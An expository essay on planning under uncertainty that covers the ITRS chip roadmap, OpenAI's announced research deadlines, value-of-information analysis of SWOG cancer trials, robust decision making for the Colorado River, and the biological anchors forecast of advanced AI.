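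MicroTech 2000's planners chose dates well ahead of the trend. Manufacturers reached 250 nm and 180 nm a year after those dates and one or two years before the dates in the 1992 edition. The industry met neither schedule, so publishing a date wasn't enough to make it come true. Companies seem to have moved as fast as technology and profits allowed, and to have used the roadmap to make sure that everything they needed arrived together. The clock-speed projections also show that a shared target can't overcome a physical obstacle that nobody knows how to remove.

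Nobody ran a proper test, which would have required the association to publish a random half of its projections and seal the rest. If the industry had met the published projections more often than the sealed ones, the difference would have measured the effect of publishing them. Comparing American companies with foreign ones wouldn't measure that effect, because the association gave the early editions away worldwide. The years after 2016 offer a weak test. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, introduced new generations in 2018, 2020 and 2022 without the ITRS, so the industry's leaders no longer needed it, although the larger and more fragmented industry of 1992 might have.

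### OpenAI's declared dates

AI companies have also announced dates for their own research. Unlike outside forecasts such as AI 2027, these dates come from organizations that can move researchers and computing power to meet them. A company can also change the definition of success or abandon the project.

In July 2023 OpenAI gave a new team, called Superalignment, four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, but Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, later said that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after forming it, before anyone had to judge whether it had met its goal.

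OpenAI announced two more dates in October 2025. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected AI systems to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave the same deadlines that month, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The goal directed the company's research. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) describes it as OpenAI's "North Star", which brought together its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

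On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". The paper defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

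The success rates are more relevant, but OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded. Success rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. This fits OpenAI's definition, since an intern works under direction, but it doesn't show how much direction a task lasting several days would need. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary, and its announcement cites no outside assessment.

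How much others should learn from the announcement depends on who judges whether the goal was met. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the company met its goal. If the company would announce success 95% of the time after meeting the goal and 50% of the time after narrowly missing it, the announcement should raise the observer's credence to 66%. If an outside judge would also report a real success 95% of the time, but would report a false one only 10% of the time, the same announcement should raise it to 90%. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why a judge who is less likely to report a false success is more useful to others.

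A deadline can also tempt a company to continue work it ought to stop. OpenAI stopped some of its work in the summer of 2026, despite its September date. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, after what it called the Hugging Face incident, which involved its own agents. When it placed further restrictions on its Astra model in August, its researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models.

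The March 2028 goal is harder to check because OpenAI has described it in several ways. In a June 2026 plan, reported in the Chinese article *奥特曼押注2028* (新智元, 2026), OpenAI said AI systems may by then be doing a considerable share of its research alongside its staff. The September announcement refers to "an automated AI researcher" that works under human supervision. A system that did a third of the company's research, mostly coding and running experiments, could meet the June description even if most people wouldn't call it a researcher. In August 2026, high-level planning still made up a minimal share of the agents' output. OpenAI could make the date much more informative by choosing the tasks, the pass mark and an outside judge before March 2028.

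## Clinical trials chosen with value-of-information estimates

SWOG is one of the research networks that the US National Cancer Institute funds to run cancer trials. Its disease committees develop proposals, and an executive committee scores each one from 1 (best) to 5 and forwards those with good scores to the institute. Over several years, researchers based mainly at the University of Washington estimated the value of proposed studies and showed the results to SWOG's committees and outside advisers. They wanted to know whether the estimates could be produced quickly enough to be useful and whether they changed anyone's mind.

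The value-of-information analysis compared the treatments doctors would choose with and without the results of a study. The gain from a study is usually measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and a year in poor health counts as less.

### An upper limit for three tests

The simplest version estimates what it would be worth to remove all doubt:

upper limit = chance that the current choice is wrong × average loss per patient if it is × number of patients.

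Carlson, Thariani and colleagues (2013), in *Value of Information Analysis within a Stakeholder-Driven Research Prioritization Process*, calculated this limit for three cancer tests. One was a set of blood markers that can reveal whether breast cancer has returned. They estimated a 43% chance that doctors were making the wrong choice about using the markers, and an average loss of $11,700 per patient if they were. With about 417,000 patients over ten years, the limit was $2.1 billion. The limit was only $33 million for the EGFR test, which guides drug treatment in advanced lung cancer. For the third test, for early lung cancer, it was $2.2 billion to $2.8 billion, depending on the stage of the disease.

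Thirteen outside advisers, including oncologists, insurers and patient advocates, had already ranked the tests. After seeing the estimates, they moved the breast cancer markers from third place to second, ahead of EGFR. Seven of the 13 said the estimates had changed their ranking. The estimates for the breast cancer markers and EGFR differed about 64-fold, so a tenfold error in either would not have reversed their order.

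This was encouraging, but the advisers had no money to allocate. An upper limit on a study's value can rule the study out but can't show that it's worth doing, because a real trial costs money and leaves some doubt. Seven researchers spent 40% of their time on the analysis for about seven months, and it cost about $250,000. SWOG's executive committee needed a much faster method.

### One trial worked through

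Bennette, Veenstra and colleagues built a quicker method in *Development and Evaluation of an Approach to Using Value of Information Analyses* (2016), using nine proposals that SWOG had reviewed between 2008 and 2013. One was for a trial in invasive bladder cancer. Surgeons who remove the bladder also take out nearby lymph nodes, and the trial would test whether removing nodes from a wider area helped. It would need 630 patients and seven years. Bennette's doctoral dissertation, *Prioritizing research* (2015), gives the full calculation.

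A value-of-information estimate starts with current beliefs about the treatment's effect. With the standard operation, 45% of patients were expected to be alive after three years without the cancer progressing, and the surgeons hoped a wider operation would raise this to 55%. None of the proposals had earlier data that could be turned directly into probabilities, so Bennette used the record of past cancer trials. New treatments had done at least slightly better than old ones in about 60% of those trials, and significantly better in about 25%. She therefore gave the wider operation a 60% chance of being better at all and a 25% chance of being at least as good as the surgeons hoped.

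The next step is to estimate the loss from choosing the wrong operation. If the cancer progresses at a constant rate, 45% of patients being progression-free after three years means an average of 3.8 years before progression, and 55% means 5.0 years. Bennette counted a year after this surgery as 0.96 QALYs. If the wider operation works as hoped but surgeons don't use it, each patient loses about 1.2 QALYs, before allowing for discounting and deaths from other causes.

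The model assumes that surgeons will switch only when the probability that the wider operation is better reaches 80%. The prior puts it at 60%, so they keep the standard one. A computer draws a possible true effect from the prior, simulates the results of a 630-patient trial, updates the probability and checks whether it has reached 80%. Averaged over many such simulated trials, including those that don't change which operation surgeons use, the gain is 0.44 QALYs per patient, worth about $43,800 at $100,000 per QALY.

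About 31,400 Americans a year would face the decision. Bennette assumed that the information would be useful for ten years, but the trial takes up seven of them. Discounted at 3% a year, the remaining three are worth about 2.4 years of patients today:

$43,800 × 31,400 × 2.4 ≈ $3.3 billion.

Elsewhere in the dissertation, Bennette assumes that a trial costs $10,000 per patient, which would be $6.3 million here. Subtracting this barely changes the total. Speed and recruitment matter far more. If the trial finished in five years, it would be worth about $5.6 billion. Of 787 trials run by SWOG and its sister networks, 18% recruited less than half the patients they needed or were on course to do so. Bennette's model gave the bladder trial a 72% chance of recruiting at least half, which cuts its expected value by more than a quarter.

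SWOG ran the trial, and its investigators reported in 2024 that the wider operation did not lengthen survival and caused more complications. In the model, such a result has no value, because surgeons would have kept the standard operation anyway. The trial was still a reasonable bet given what was known before it began. The result was also useful to patients whose surgeons had already adopted the wider operation, but the model does not include them.

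### Comparing the estimates with SWOG's choices

The quick method worked for eight of the nine proposals. Each analysis took one researcher four or five hours, or about a week including checks with SWOG's doctors. The exception was a proposed breast cancer trial of bone-strengthening drugs, which SWOG had rejected. The trial's main measure was survival, but the drugs were expected to differ in their effects on quality of life.

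Trying to build a model could expose a badly designed trial. The investigators in one pancreatic cancer proposal planned to detect an improvement in survival from 6 months to 10. But the 6-month figure was for a drug that neither group would receive, and the investigators hadn't said which of the two treatments they expected to do better.

SWOG had approved five of the nine proposals. Valuing a QALY at $150,000 and allowing for failed recruitment, Bennette estimated that these five would produce health gains worth $11.3 billion. By the same estimate, a different set of six would have produced $26.3 billion with about 200 fewer patients. That set included the two proposals with the highest estimates, both of which SWOG had rejected.

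The $15 billion difference is probably too high, because Bennette's alternative set consists of the proposals with the highest estimates, which tend to be overestimates (the optimizer's curse). She also calls the gain an upper bound, since SWOG may have rejected proposals for good reasons that the model doesn't include. The comparison doesn't show whether the committee's choices or the model's were better.

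### Scores changed but decisions did not

The real test came between February 2015 and December 2016, when the executive committee scored nine new proposals before and after seeing the estimates. Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, reported these results:

| Cancer (planned patients) | Estimated value, $ billion | Score before | Score after |
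| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown origin (600) | 16.4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Bladder (616) | 2.4 | 2.75 | 2.50 |
| Breast (276) | 2.4 | 2.75 | 2.88 |
| Pancreatic (132) | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.83 |
| Breast (60) | −0.03 | 2.88 | 3.38 |
| Breast (1,000) | −0.07 | 2.50 | 2.56 |
| Stomach (219) | −1.1 | 2.50 | 3.40 |
| Colorectal (86) | −1.1 | 2.22 | 2.50 |
| Colorectal (102) | −2.1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

Information is normally worth at least zero to someone who can ignore it. The negative values arise because the researchers assumed that American doctors adopt a more effective treatment whatever it costs. A successful trial of a very expensive drug can then increase spending by more than the value of the extra health, which the researchers set at $150,000 per QALY.

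Eight of the nine scores changed after the committee saw the estimates, but no proposal moved between "approve" and "reject". The proposal with by far the highest estimated value had the worst score before and the joint worst afterward.

The committee seems to have paid some attention to the estimates. Scores for the five proposals with negative values worsened by an average of 0.55 points, compared with 0.05 for the other four. The rank correlation between the committee's order and the order of the estimates, which would be 1 if they matched perfectly, rose from about −0.4 to 0.1. But nine proposals are too few to rule out chance, and Carlson and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the estimates and the changes in score. There was also no control group, so some scores might have worsened because the committee looked at the proposals twice.

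In a final survey of 12 committee members, five supported adding the estimates to the review process, five were neutral and two were opposed. Among the nine who answered surveys both before and after, the average importance given to economic value rose from 3.8 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, while that of scientific contribution stayed at 6.0. An estimate of economic value was therefore unlikely to win support for a proposal that the committee considered scientifically weak.

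PCORI, the American research institute that paid for the pilot, warns that the results may not apply to other networks, but earlier British pilots had a similar outcome. According to Carlson and colleagues, the British committees found the estimates "interesting and potentially useful" but did not change any decisions because of them. Some members were unfamiliar with the method, and others doubted the quality or relevance of the models.

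### Use by other funders

Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, wrote that funders mostly set research priorities by consensus among experts and other interested parties. Recent work has applied value-of-information estimates to narrower decisions. In January 2026, *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* added a value-of-information criterion to its advice for researchers who test ways of running trials, such as methods of recruiting patients. The guidance already had five criteria for deciding whether to repeat such a test, but the evidence is so sparse that those criteria would rarely lead anyone to stop testing. The new criterion, based on the value of more evidence, gives researchers a way to decide that they have enough.

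*A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* (Dymock, Marsh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea within a single trial, where researchers can change the plan as results come in. Both developments help researchers decide whether to collect more data on a question they have already chosen. Neither shows that funders now use the estimates to choose between questions.

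### Objections from SWOG's doctors

Some investigators complained that their trials were valued lower because of drug prices they couldn't control. Prices did have a large effect. One prostate cancer trial among the earlier nine was valued at $1.0 billion for its health benefits alone, but at minus $4.2 billion once the model included treatment costs. Other SWOG members thought it would be "naïve and shortsighted" to ignore costs. The researchers responded by reporting the value with and without costs, which left the committee to decide how much costs mattered.

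Doctors who studied rare cancers objected that multiplying by the number of patients would always favour common ones, so the researchers added a figure per patient. Bennette argues that a committee can still favour rare cancers, but can use the estimates to see how much health it gives up by doing so. The model also does not count the value of running trials that drug companies are unlikely to fund, which SWOG sees as part of its mission.

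Expert beliefs were harder to deal with because SWOG's doctors struggled to say how uncertain they were about a treatment, and those proposing a trial had reason to be optimistic. For the new proposals, the researchers either used historical success rates or surveyed the whole disease committee, showing its members the 60% and 25% figures as a guide.

Optimism about a treatment can make a trial look less valuable. In a simplified version of the bladder model, without discounting or deaths from other causes, knowing the true effect is worth about 0.76 QALYs per patient under the historical rates. If the surgeons instead gave the wider operation an 85% chance of being better and a 50% chance of being as good as they hoped, the value would fall to about 0.07, because 85% is above the 80% threshold and the model assumes that surgeons have already switched. If they would wait for a trial before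 switching, the same beliefs make the information worth about 1.5 QALYs, roughly twenty times as much.

Using historical rates doesn't remove the influence of the proposal's writers either. The model gives a 25% chance to whatever improvement they hope for. If the bladder surgeons had hoped for 60% of patients without progression instead of 55%, the 0.76 would have risen to about 1.35 without any new evidence. A funder could guard against this by comparing the hoped-for improvement with those achieved in similar trials.

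The models are also very simple, with at most three states of health. Six of the nine earlier proposals measured something other than survival, such as the time until the cancer grew, so Bennette had to use other studies to estimate the effect on survival. The chairs of the disease committees reviewed the models and agreed that they captured the main differences between the treatments. Their agreement offers some reassurance about the medicine, but less about how doctors would respond to the results. SWOG's *Study Shows Impact of NCI Cancer Trials* reports that 82 of 182 large trials, or 45%, influenced practice. Doctors' responses affect the ranking only if they are more likely to act on some trials than on others. If they would act on one trial's result 80% of the time and another's only 20%, a ranking that ignores the difference misjudges the trials' relative value by a factor of four.

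### Why trials are an easier case

A new cancer drug differs from earlier ones in some ways, but it belongs to a large class of new treatments, many of which researchers have tested against old ones. The historical 60% and 25% come from decades of such trials. Cancer registries count patients, so the number who will face a decision is fairly well known. The foundation's trustees had no comparable data for a severe solar storm.

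Trial results also let forecasters check their estimates. SWOG and its sister networks opened 787 trials of the relevant kinds in 12 years, or more than 60 a year. If forecasters gave each of 100 new treatments a 25% chance of working as well as hoped and only 10 did, the gap would be too large to be bad luck, and they could lower the figure for the next 100. The results can also show where a single average is misleading. *Impact of Molecular Profiling on Therapy Management in Breast Cancer* describes a SWOG trial of 5,083 women with a common type of breast cancer, in which chemotherapy raised disease-free survival from 89.0% to 93.9% among women who had not reached menopause but made almost no difference among those who had.

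This feedback covers only part of the estimate. The bladder trial showed whether the wider operation worked, but not how many surgeons would have adopted it without the trial. To learn more about that, researchers could ask surgeons before each trial starts what they plan to do, then check what they do once the results are out.

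## The Colorado River study, which planned without agreed probabilities

The researchers who valued clinical trials could draw on decades of past results, but even a long record can give a bad estimate. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations* recounts that in 1922 seven US states divided up the Colorado River on the assumption that it carried about 18 million acre-feet (maf) a year, its estimated average since 1906. (An acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot, or about 1,233 cubic metres.) The states allotted 7.5 maf a year to the Upper Basin (mainly Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the same to the Lower Basin (mainly Arizona, California and Nevada). But those sixteen years had been unusually wet. Since 2000 the river has averaged only about 12.4 maf a year, so the states have rights to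 more water than it carries.

Robust decision making is the main alternative to planning around a best guess. Analysts test several plans against many possible futures and look for ones that do acceptably well in most of them, without first agreeing how likely each future is. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the Colorado River's largest dams, began exploring such methods in its 2012 study of the basin's water supply and demand, according to *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022). The bureau asked RAND to join the study team in January 2012.

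### 23,508 futures

RAND describes the method as a repeated sequence of steps, including framing the decision, testing each strategy across the futures, finding where it fails and comparing the trade-offs. For the river, framing the decision meant choosing which uncertainties to vary and what would count as failure.

The study team took possible river flows up to 2060 from four sources:

| Source of the flows | Number of sequences |
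| --- | --- |
| Measurements since 1906 | 103 |
| Tree rings, which record wet and dry years back to the year 762 | 1,244 |
| Measured flows, rearranged to follow the wet and dry spells in the tree rings | 500 |
| Climate models | 112 |

They combined these 1,959 sequences with six projections of water demand and two assumptions about how Reclamation would run the reservoirs after 2026. That gave 1,959 × 6 × 2 = 23,508 futures. A computer model, the Colorado River Simulation System, then worked out what would happen to the reservoirs in each one. At its core is a simple balance:

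storage next month = storage now + inflow − deliveries − evaporation.

The team tracked many measures of failure, covering water deliveries, hydropower, recreation and wildlife, but two mattered most. The Upper Basin failed if less than 75 million acre-feet flowed past Lee Ferry, the dividing point between the basins, in any ten-year period. The 1922 agreement bars the upper states from reducing the flow below that amount. The Lower Basin failed if Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, fell below an elevation of 1,000 feet.

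### Finding the conditions for failure

The team first ran the futures with no new projects, to see when the existing system would fail. To find out what the failing futures had in common, they used scenario discovery, a statistical search for a few simple conditions that separate the failures from the successes. The search algorithm starts with all the futures and repeatedly trims off a thin slice, such as those with the highest average flow, choosing whichever slice most increases the share of failures among those that remain. Analysts judge the result by two ratios:

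coverage = failures that meet the conditions / all failures

density = failures that meet the conditions / all futures that meet the conditions.

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 futures fail. If 3,000 futures have an average flow below some limit, and 1,800 of them fail, that condition has a coverage of 90% and a density of 60%. Adding a severe drought as a second condition might leave 2,000 futures, of which 1,600 fail, so coverage and density would both be 80%. The analyst has to decide whether the higher density is worth missing another 200 failures.

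For the river, the search produced these conditions:

| Failure | Average flow over the whole period | Average flow in the driest eight years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upper Basin: too little water past Lee Ferry | below 13.8 maf a year | below 11.2 maf a year |
| Lower Basin: Lake Mead below 1,000 feet | below 15 maf a year | below 13 maf a year |

The Lower Basin was therefore in danger even if the river's flow fell only a little below its twentieth-century average. If the flows since 2000 continued, they would meet both conditions for that danger.

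Planners can use these conditions to decide what to monitor (the long-run average flow and the length and severity of droughts) and to help rank research. The team varied demand as well as flow, but neither set of conditions includes demand. So a hydrologist who can narrow the range for average flow, or find out how often eight-year droughts occurred in past centuries, would probably help the basin's planners more than a demographer with a better population forecast. This holds only within the ranges the team tested. According to a University of Arizona workshop summary, earlier scenario work in the basin, including the 2012 study, did not explicitly focus on extreme climate, economic and policy conditions occurring together.

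### Comparing the strategies

The public and the basin's water agencies had suggested more than 150 ways to close the gap between supply and demand. The team grouped the more promising ones into four portfolios. One included almost every feasible option, one favoured technically reliable options, and one favoured options that did less harm to the environment. The fourth contained only options found in both the reliability and the environmental portfolios. The simulation added projects from a portfolio only when reservoir levels and recent flows showed that trouble was approaching, so in wet futures the basin avoided the cost of unnecessary desalination plants.

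*New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012) reports that urban conservation, agricultural conservation and groundwater desalination were consistently effective. Other options, such as ocean desalination, involved harder trade-offs and might be needed only in futures that called for more investment. Circle of Blue's *Major Federal Study Sets Foundation for Colorado River Basin's Future* puts the cost of an extra 7 million acre-feet a year by 2060 at $2 billion to $7 billion annually. Carly Jerla, one of the study's managers, advised readers to use the cost estimates to compare options, not to predict actual costs. The study did not use probabilities for the futures, but it still needed rough cost estimates.

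Planners can also leave the probabilities until the end. Suppose a desalination project costs $2 billion and would prevent $10 billion of losses if the average flow falls below 13.8 maf, but is useless otherwise. It is worth building if the chance of such a low flow is above 20%. Someone who thinks the chance is 30% and someone who thinks it is 80% can both support the project without settling their disagreement. This is probably the best practical argument for the method. The trustees in the first section could use their 15% threshold for a severe solar storm in the same way, but only if they trusted the other numbers in their table.

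### Planning for the years after 2026

Reclamation's rules for sharing shortages expire at the end of 2026. Maven's Notebook's *A new lens on the Colorado River* (2025) explains that the agency developed those rules in 2007 using futures drawn from the whole historical flow record. As a result, no simulated year could be drier than the driest year in that record.

The Bureau of Reclamation wrote in January 2026 that the river would probably become drier, but that scientists had no consensus on how to assign probabilities to future flows. It described its framework for the new rules as "a non-probabilistic approach". Its *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) divides the work into a robustness analysis, which measures how well each set of rules meets its goals across a broad range of flows, and a vulnerability analysis, which looks for the flows in which that set is likely to fail. For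 the final version, engineers simulated each set of rules with 400 flow sequences, according to RiverWare (2026), whose software runs the river model.

The Bureau of Reclamation's draft environmental study, *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026), found several ways to balance water use against storage if conditions improve, but also found that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts might not stabilise the reservoirs. Audubon (2026) and other conservation groups welcomed the draft because it no longer assumed that the river would soon recover.

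The analysis did not get the states to agree on who should use less water. They missed a federal deadline in February, and by the summer the combined storage in Lake Mead and Lake Powell, the large reservoir upstream, was at its lowest since 1957, according to KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026). On 21 August the Interior Department (2026), Reclamation's parent department, adopted a ten-year framework that allows annual releases from Lake Powell of 5 to 12 maf and Lower Basin cuts of up to 3 maf. Within those limits, the department expects to set detailed rules every two years unless the states agree on something longer. The rules for 2027 and 2028 cut the Lower Basin's use by 1.25 maf a year. Nevada sued three days later, arguing in part that the government had failed to consider a reasonable range of alternatives, according to the National Law Review's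 *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026).

Revising the rules every two years makes sense when nobody knows how quickly the river will dry. It also makes it hard to judge whether the framework is a robust plan, because the most important decisions haven't been made yet.

### The case for robust satisficing

Many people who use these methods also recommend a rule for making the final choice. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, call it robust satisficing, where "satisficing" means settling for a result that is good enough instead of seeking the best. In its simplest form, the rule favours the plan with the highest score on

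robustness = futures in which the plan is good enough / all futures.

The rule's appeal is clearest when a best guess could be badly wrong. Suppose plan A has a net benefit of $10 billion if the river keeps its current flow but loses $20 billion if it dries up, while plan B has a net benefit of $5 billion if the flow holds and $4 billion if it doesn't. If the best guess is a 10% chance of drying, A has the higher expected value, at $7 billion to B's $4.9 billion. But if the evidence is consistent with any chance between 5% and 50%, A's expected value could be as low as −$5 billion, while B's never falls below $4.5 billion. If an expected value of $4 billion is good enough, B is satisfactory across the whole range, but A is satisfactory only if the chance of drying is at most 20%.

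Mogensen and Thorstad point out that some other rules for imprecise credences, such as the 5% to 50% range here, don't address this worry. One permits any plan that is best under at least one of the allowed probabilities, so it would permit A. Another ranks plans only by their worst case, regardless of how they do under more moderate assumptions. On the Colorado, a worst-case rule might not separate the plans, since every plan could fail in the driest futures.

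### Counting futures equally

The central objection is that the robustness score looks a lot like a probability. If all the futures are equally likely, and a plan is worth 1 when it is good enough and 0 when it isn't, its expected value equals its robustness score. The operations researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged this equivalence in 1972. A planner who says nobody can assign probabilities to the futures, and then picks the plan that succeeds in the most futures, seems to have assigned equal probabilities without saying so.

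The way the 2012 flow sequences are weighted could change which plan looks more robust. Weighting every sequence equally gives the 1,244 tree-ring sequences 64% of the weight and the climate models only 6%, while weighting the four sources equally gives each 25%. Suppose one plan fails in 60% of the climate-model futures and 10% of the others, while a second plan fails in 20% and 15%. The first plan looks more robust when sequences are weighted equally, failing in 13% of futures compared with 15% for the second. The second looks more robust when sources are weighted equally, failing in 16% compared with 23% for the first. The tree-ring sequences are numerous only because the trees are old, which has little to do with how closely the next fifty years will resemble the Middle Ages.

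Mogensen and Thorstad offer a reply for a version of the rule that counts probability distributions instead of futures. They argue that a weighting over a set is a probability only if exactly one member of the set is the true one. If the evidence supports nothing more precise than "between 5% and 50%", no single figure in that range is the correct one, so saying that a plan does well across most of the range does not mean that it will probably do well.

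The philosophers aren't sure how persuasive this reply is, for two reasons. Writers on deep uncertainty often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. More seriously, analysts usually count futures, and the reply doesn't work for futures because exactly one will happen. The philosophers find the objection harder to evade in that case, and I think they are right.

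Analysts can avoid much of the problem by not using the count to choose a strategy. Robert Lempert and colleagues, who helped develop robust decision making at RAND, wrote in 2006 that the method "does not determine the best strategy" but reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider. The mix of futures still affects the coverage and density of the conditions that scenario discovery finds. But the river model will predict trouble for Lake Mead under a long drought no matter how many droughts the analysts include. Analysts can also repeat the comparison with different weights and, if the ranking changes, as in the example above, treat it as unsettled. Somebody still has to judge whether a drier river is likely enough to justify an expensive project, but can do so openly.

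### What counts as good enough

Users of the method often define "good enough" by regret, meaning how much worse a plan does than the best available plan in the same future. Mogensen and Thorstad object that adding a new plan can then reverse how the existing plans rank. Suppose plan A has low regret in 55% of futures and plan B in the other 45%. Engineers then propose plan C, which does far better than A in 20% of futures, all within A's 55%, and poorly everywhere else. A now has low regret in only 35% of futures, so B moves ahead of it, although neither plan has changed.

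A fixed standard, such as keeping Lake Mead above 1,000 feet, avoids this. It also identifies disasters that nobody can prevent. If the river becomes so dry that every plan empties the reservoirs, each plan has little regret even though all of them have failed. Defenders of regret reply that officials want to avoid choices that will look foolish beside the alternatives. That is a reasonable concern for someone who may have to explain the decision in court, but Mogensen and Thorstad give this concern much less weight.

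Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why a planner should look for a plan that is good enough in most futures rather than the best in most futures. They compare the choice to an election in which each possible future votes. If 60% of voters prefer a mixture of carbon taxes and subsidies to a tax alone, the mixture wins. But if there are two versions of the mixture and each gets 30%, the tax wins with 40%. Letting people vote for every option they find acceptable largely avoids this problem, and robust satisficing, the "good enough" rule, works the same way. This argument shows that the rule is better than choosing the plan that is best in most futures, but other voting methods might be better still, which Mogensen and Thorstad consider the strongest obstacle to defending the rule.

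There is also no track record showing whether planning without agreed probabilities leads to better decisions than using a probabilistic forecast. The plans are meant to work for decades, and existing studies mostly examine how officials use and perceive the planning tools. The Colorado's recent decline makes the 2012 warnings look sensible, but it doesn't show that a good probabilistic forecast would have led to worse decisions.

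### What the river model made possible

Research funders would struggle to copy the Colorado study because they usually have nothing like the river model. Reclamation's engineers know how much water each reservoir holds at a given level, and they can check the model against decades of measurements. They don't know how much water will arrive, but they have a good idea of what will happen to the reservoirs once it does.

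The trustees have no such model for their $10 million. Engineers could simulate how a solar storm damages transformers, but nobody has a tested equation for how much of that damage a research programme would prevent. The trustees can still write down a dozen different storms and ask which programme would help in most of them, which might reveal an assumption they had all been making. Some fields may have no robust plan to find, as some forecasters of advanced AI claim about their own. Running 23,508 futures through a guess about how research spending reduces the harm would show the trustees what the guess implies, but not whether it is correct.

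## The biological anchors forecast of advanced AI

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Like the engineers who planned for the Colorado River, she had no agreed probabilities, and she also lacked a tested model like the one they had of the reservoirs. She still produced a full set of probabilities by comparing the computation that brains use with the computation that companies would be able to buy.

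### From brains to a date

Scott Alexander explains Cotra's method in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). The method starts with the human brain, which has about 10¹⁵ synapses. Each fires roughly once a second and does perhaps one FLOP (a single arithmetic operation on a computer), so the brain does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Joe Carlsmith, her colleague at Open Philanthropy, had put the plausible range at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Cotra assumed that engineers would be ten times less efficient than nature, so a human-level AI would need 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run.

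Training an AI takes far more computation than running it. At about 10 FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number in a neural network), Cotra's AI would have 10¹⁵ parameters, ten thousand times as many as GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. From earlier experiments on how training costs grow with size, she estimated that training it would take at least 10³⁰ FLOP. The exact figure depended on the "horizon", meaning how long the AI must act before it learns whether it did well. An AI learning to write sentences might find out within minutes, but one learning to run companies might have to wait years. (The time horizons that researchers later measured on real tasks are a different quantity.)

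Cotra also considered three other anchors, or reference points for the amount of training:

| Anchor | Training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One human childhood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
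| All of animal evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The childhood figure is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for about 10⁹ seconds. For evolution, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals alive at any time and by 10⁵ FLOP per second for each animal. She treated them all as nematode worms because other animals barely affect the total. Her weights on the anchors add up to 90%. She kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*.

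Each anchor had a wide distribution, and the combined median was about 10³⁵ FLOP (Alexander, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Astral Codex Ten). A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so a training run of that size would have cost about $10¹⁸, far more than all the money in the world. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the amount required every two to three years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and that cost to double every two years afterward, up to about 1% of GDP.

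In a simplified calculation, these trends cut the cost of the training run about 2.5-million-fold by 2049, to $400 billion, if algorithms halve the requirement every three years. By then 1% of American GDP would be about $500 billion, assuming growth of 3% a year, so somebody could afford the run. Cotra's full model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

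The model only estimates when one expensive method of building advanced AI will become affordable. Advanced AI could arrive earlier if someone finds a cheaper method, or later if other obstacles remain once the computation is affordable. Cotra thought these possibilities roughly balanced and treated the result as a central estimate.

### What the forecast changed at Open Philanthropy

The podcast AXRP introduced its interview with Cotra, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), by saying that people who hope to shape a technology need to know when it might appear. Open Philanthropy was one of the largest funders of AI safety research, so such a forecast would be useful to it. But when Cotra released the work in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she called the estimates "very much in flux", said that the conclusions did not yet reflect the organisation's "institutional view", and didn't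 say which grants would change if the forecast changed.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, called the biological anchors forecast the one he found most informative. He also argued on the blog that it was better for bounding the date of transformative AI than for pinpointing it. If the trends continued, even some of the most extreme computing requirements would probably become affordable this century, and that conclusion depends on fewer guesses than a median of 2052 does.

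The evidence about the forecast's effect on grants is thin, and much of it consists of recollections from an argument in December 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky started the argument with *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025), in which he accused Open Philanthropy of letting badly reasoned late dates for advanced AI control its funding. He recalled its staff telling him that his own group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly Cotra's view.

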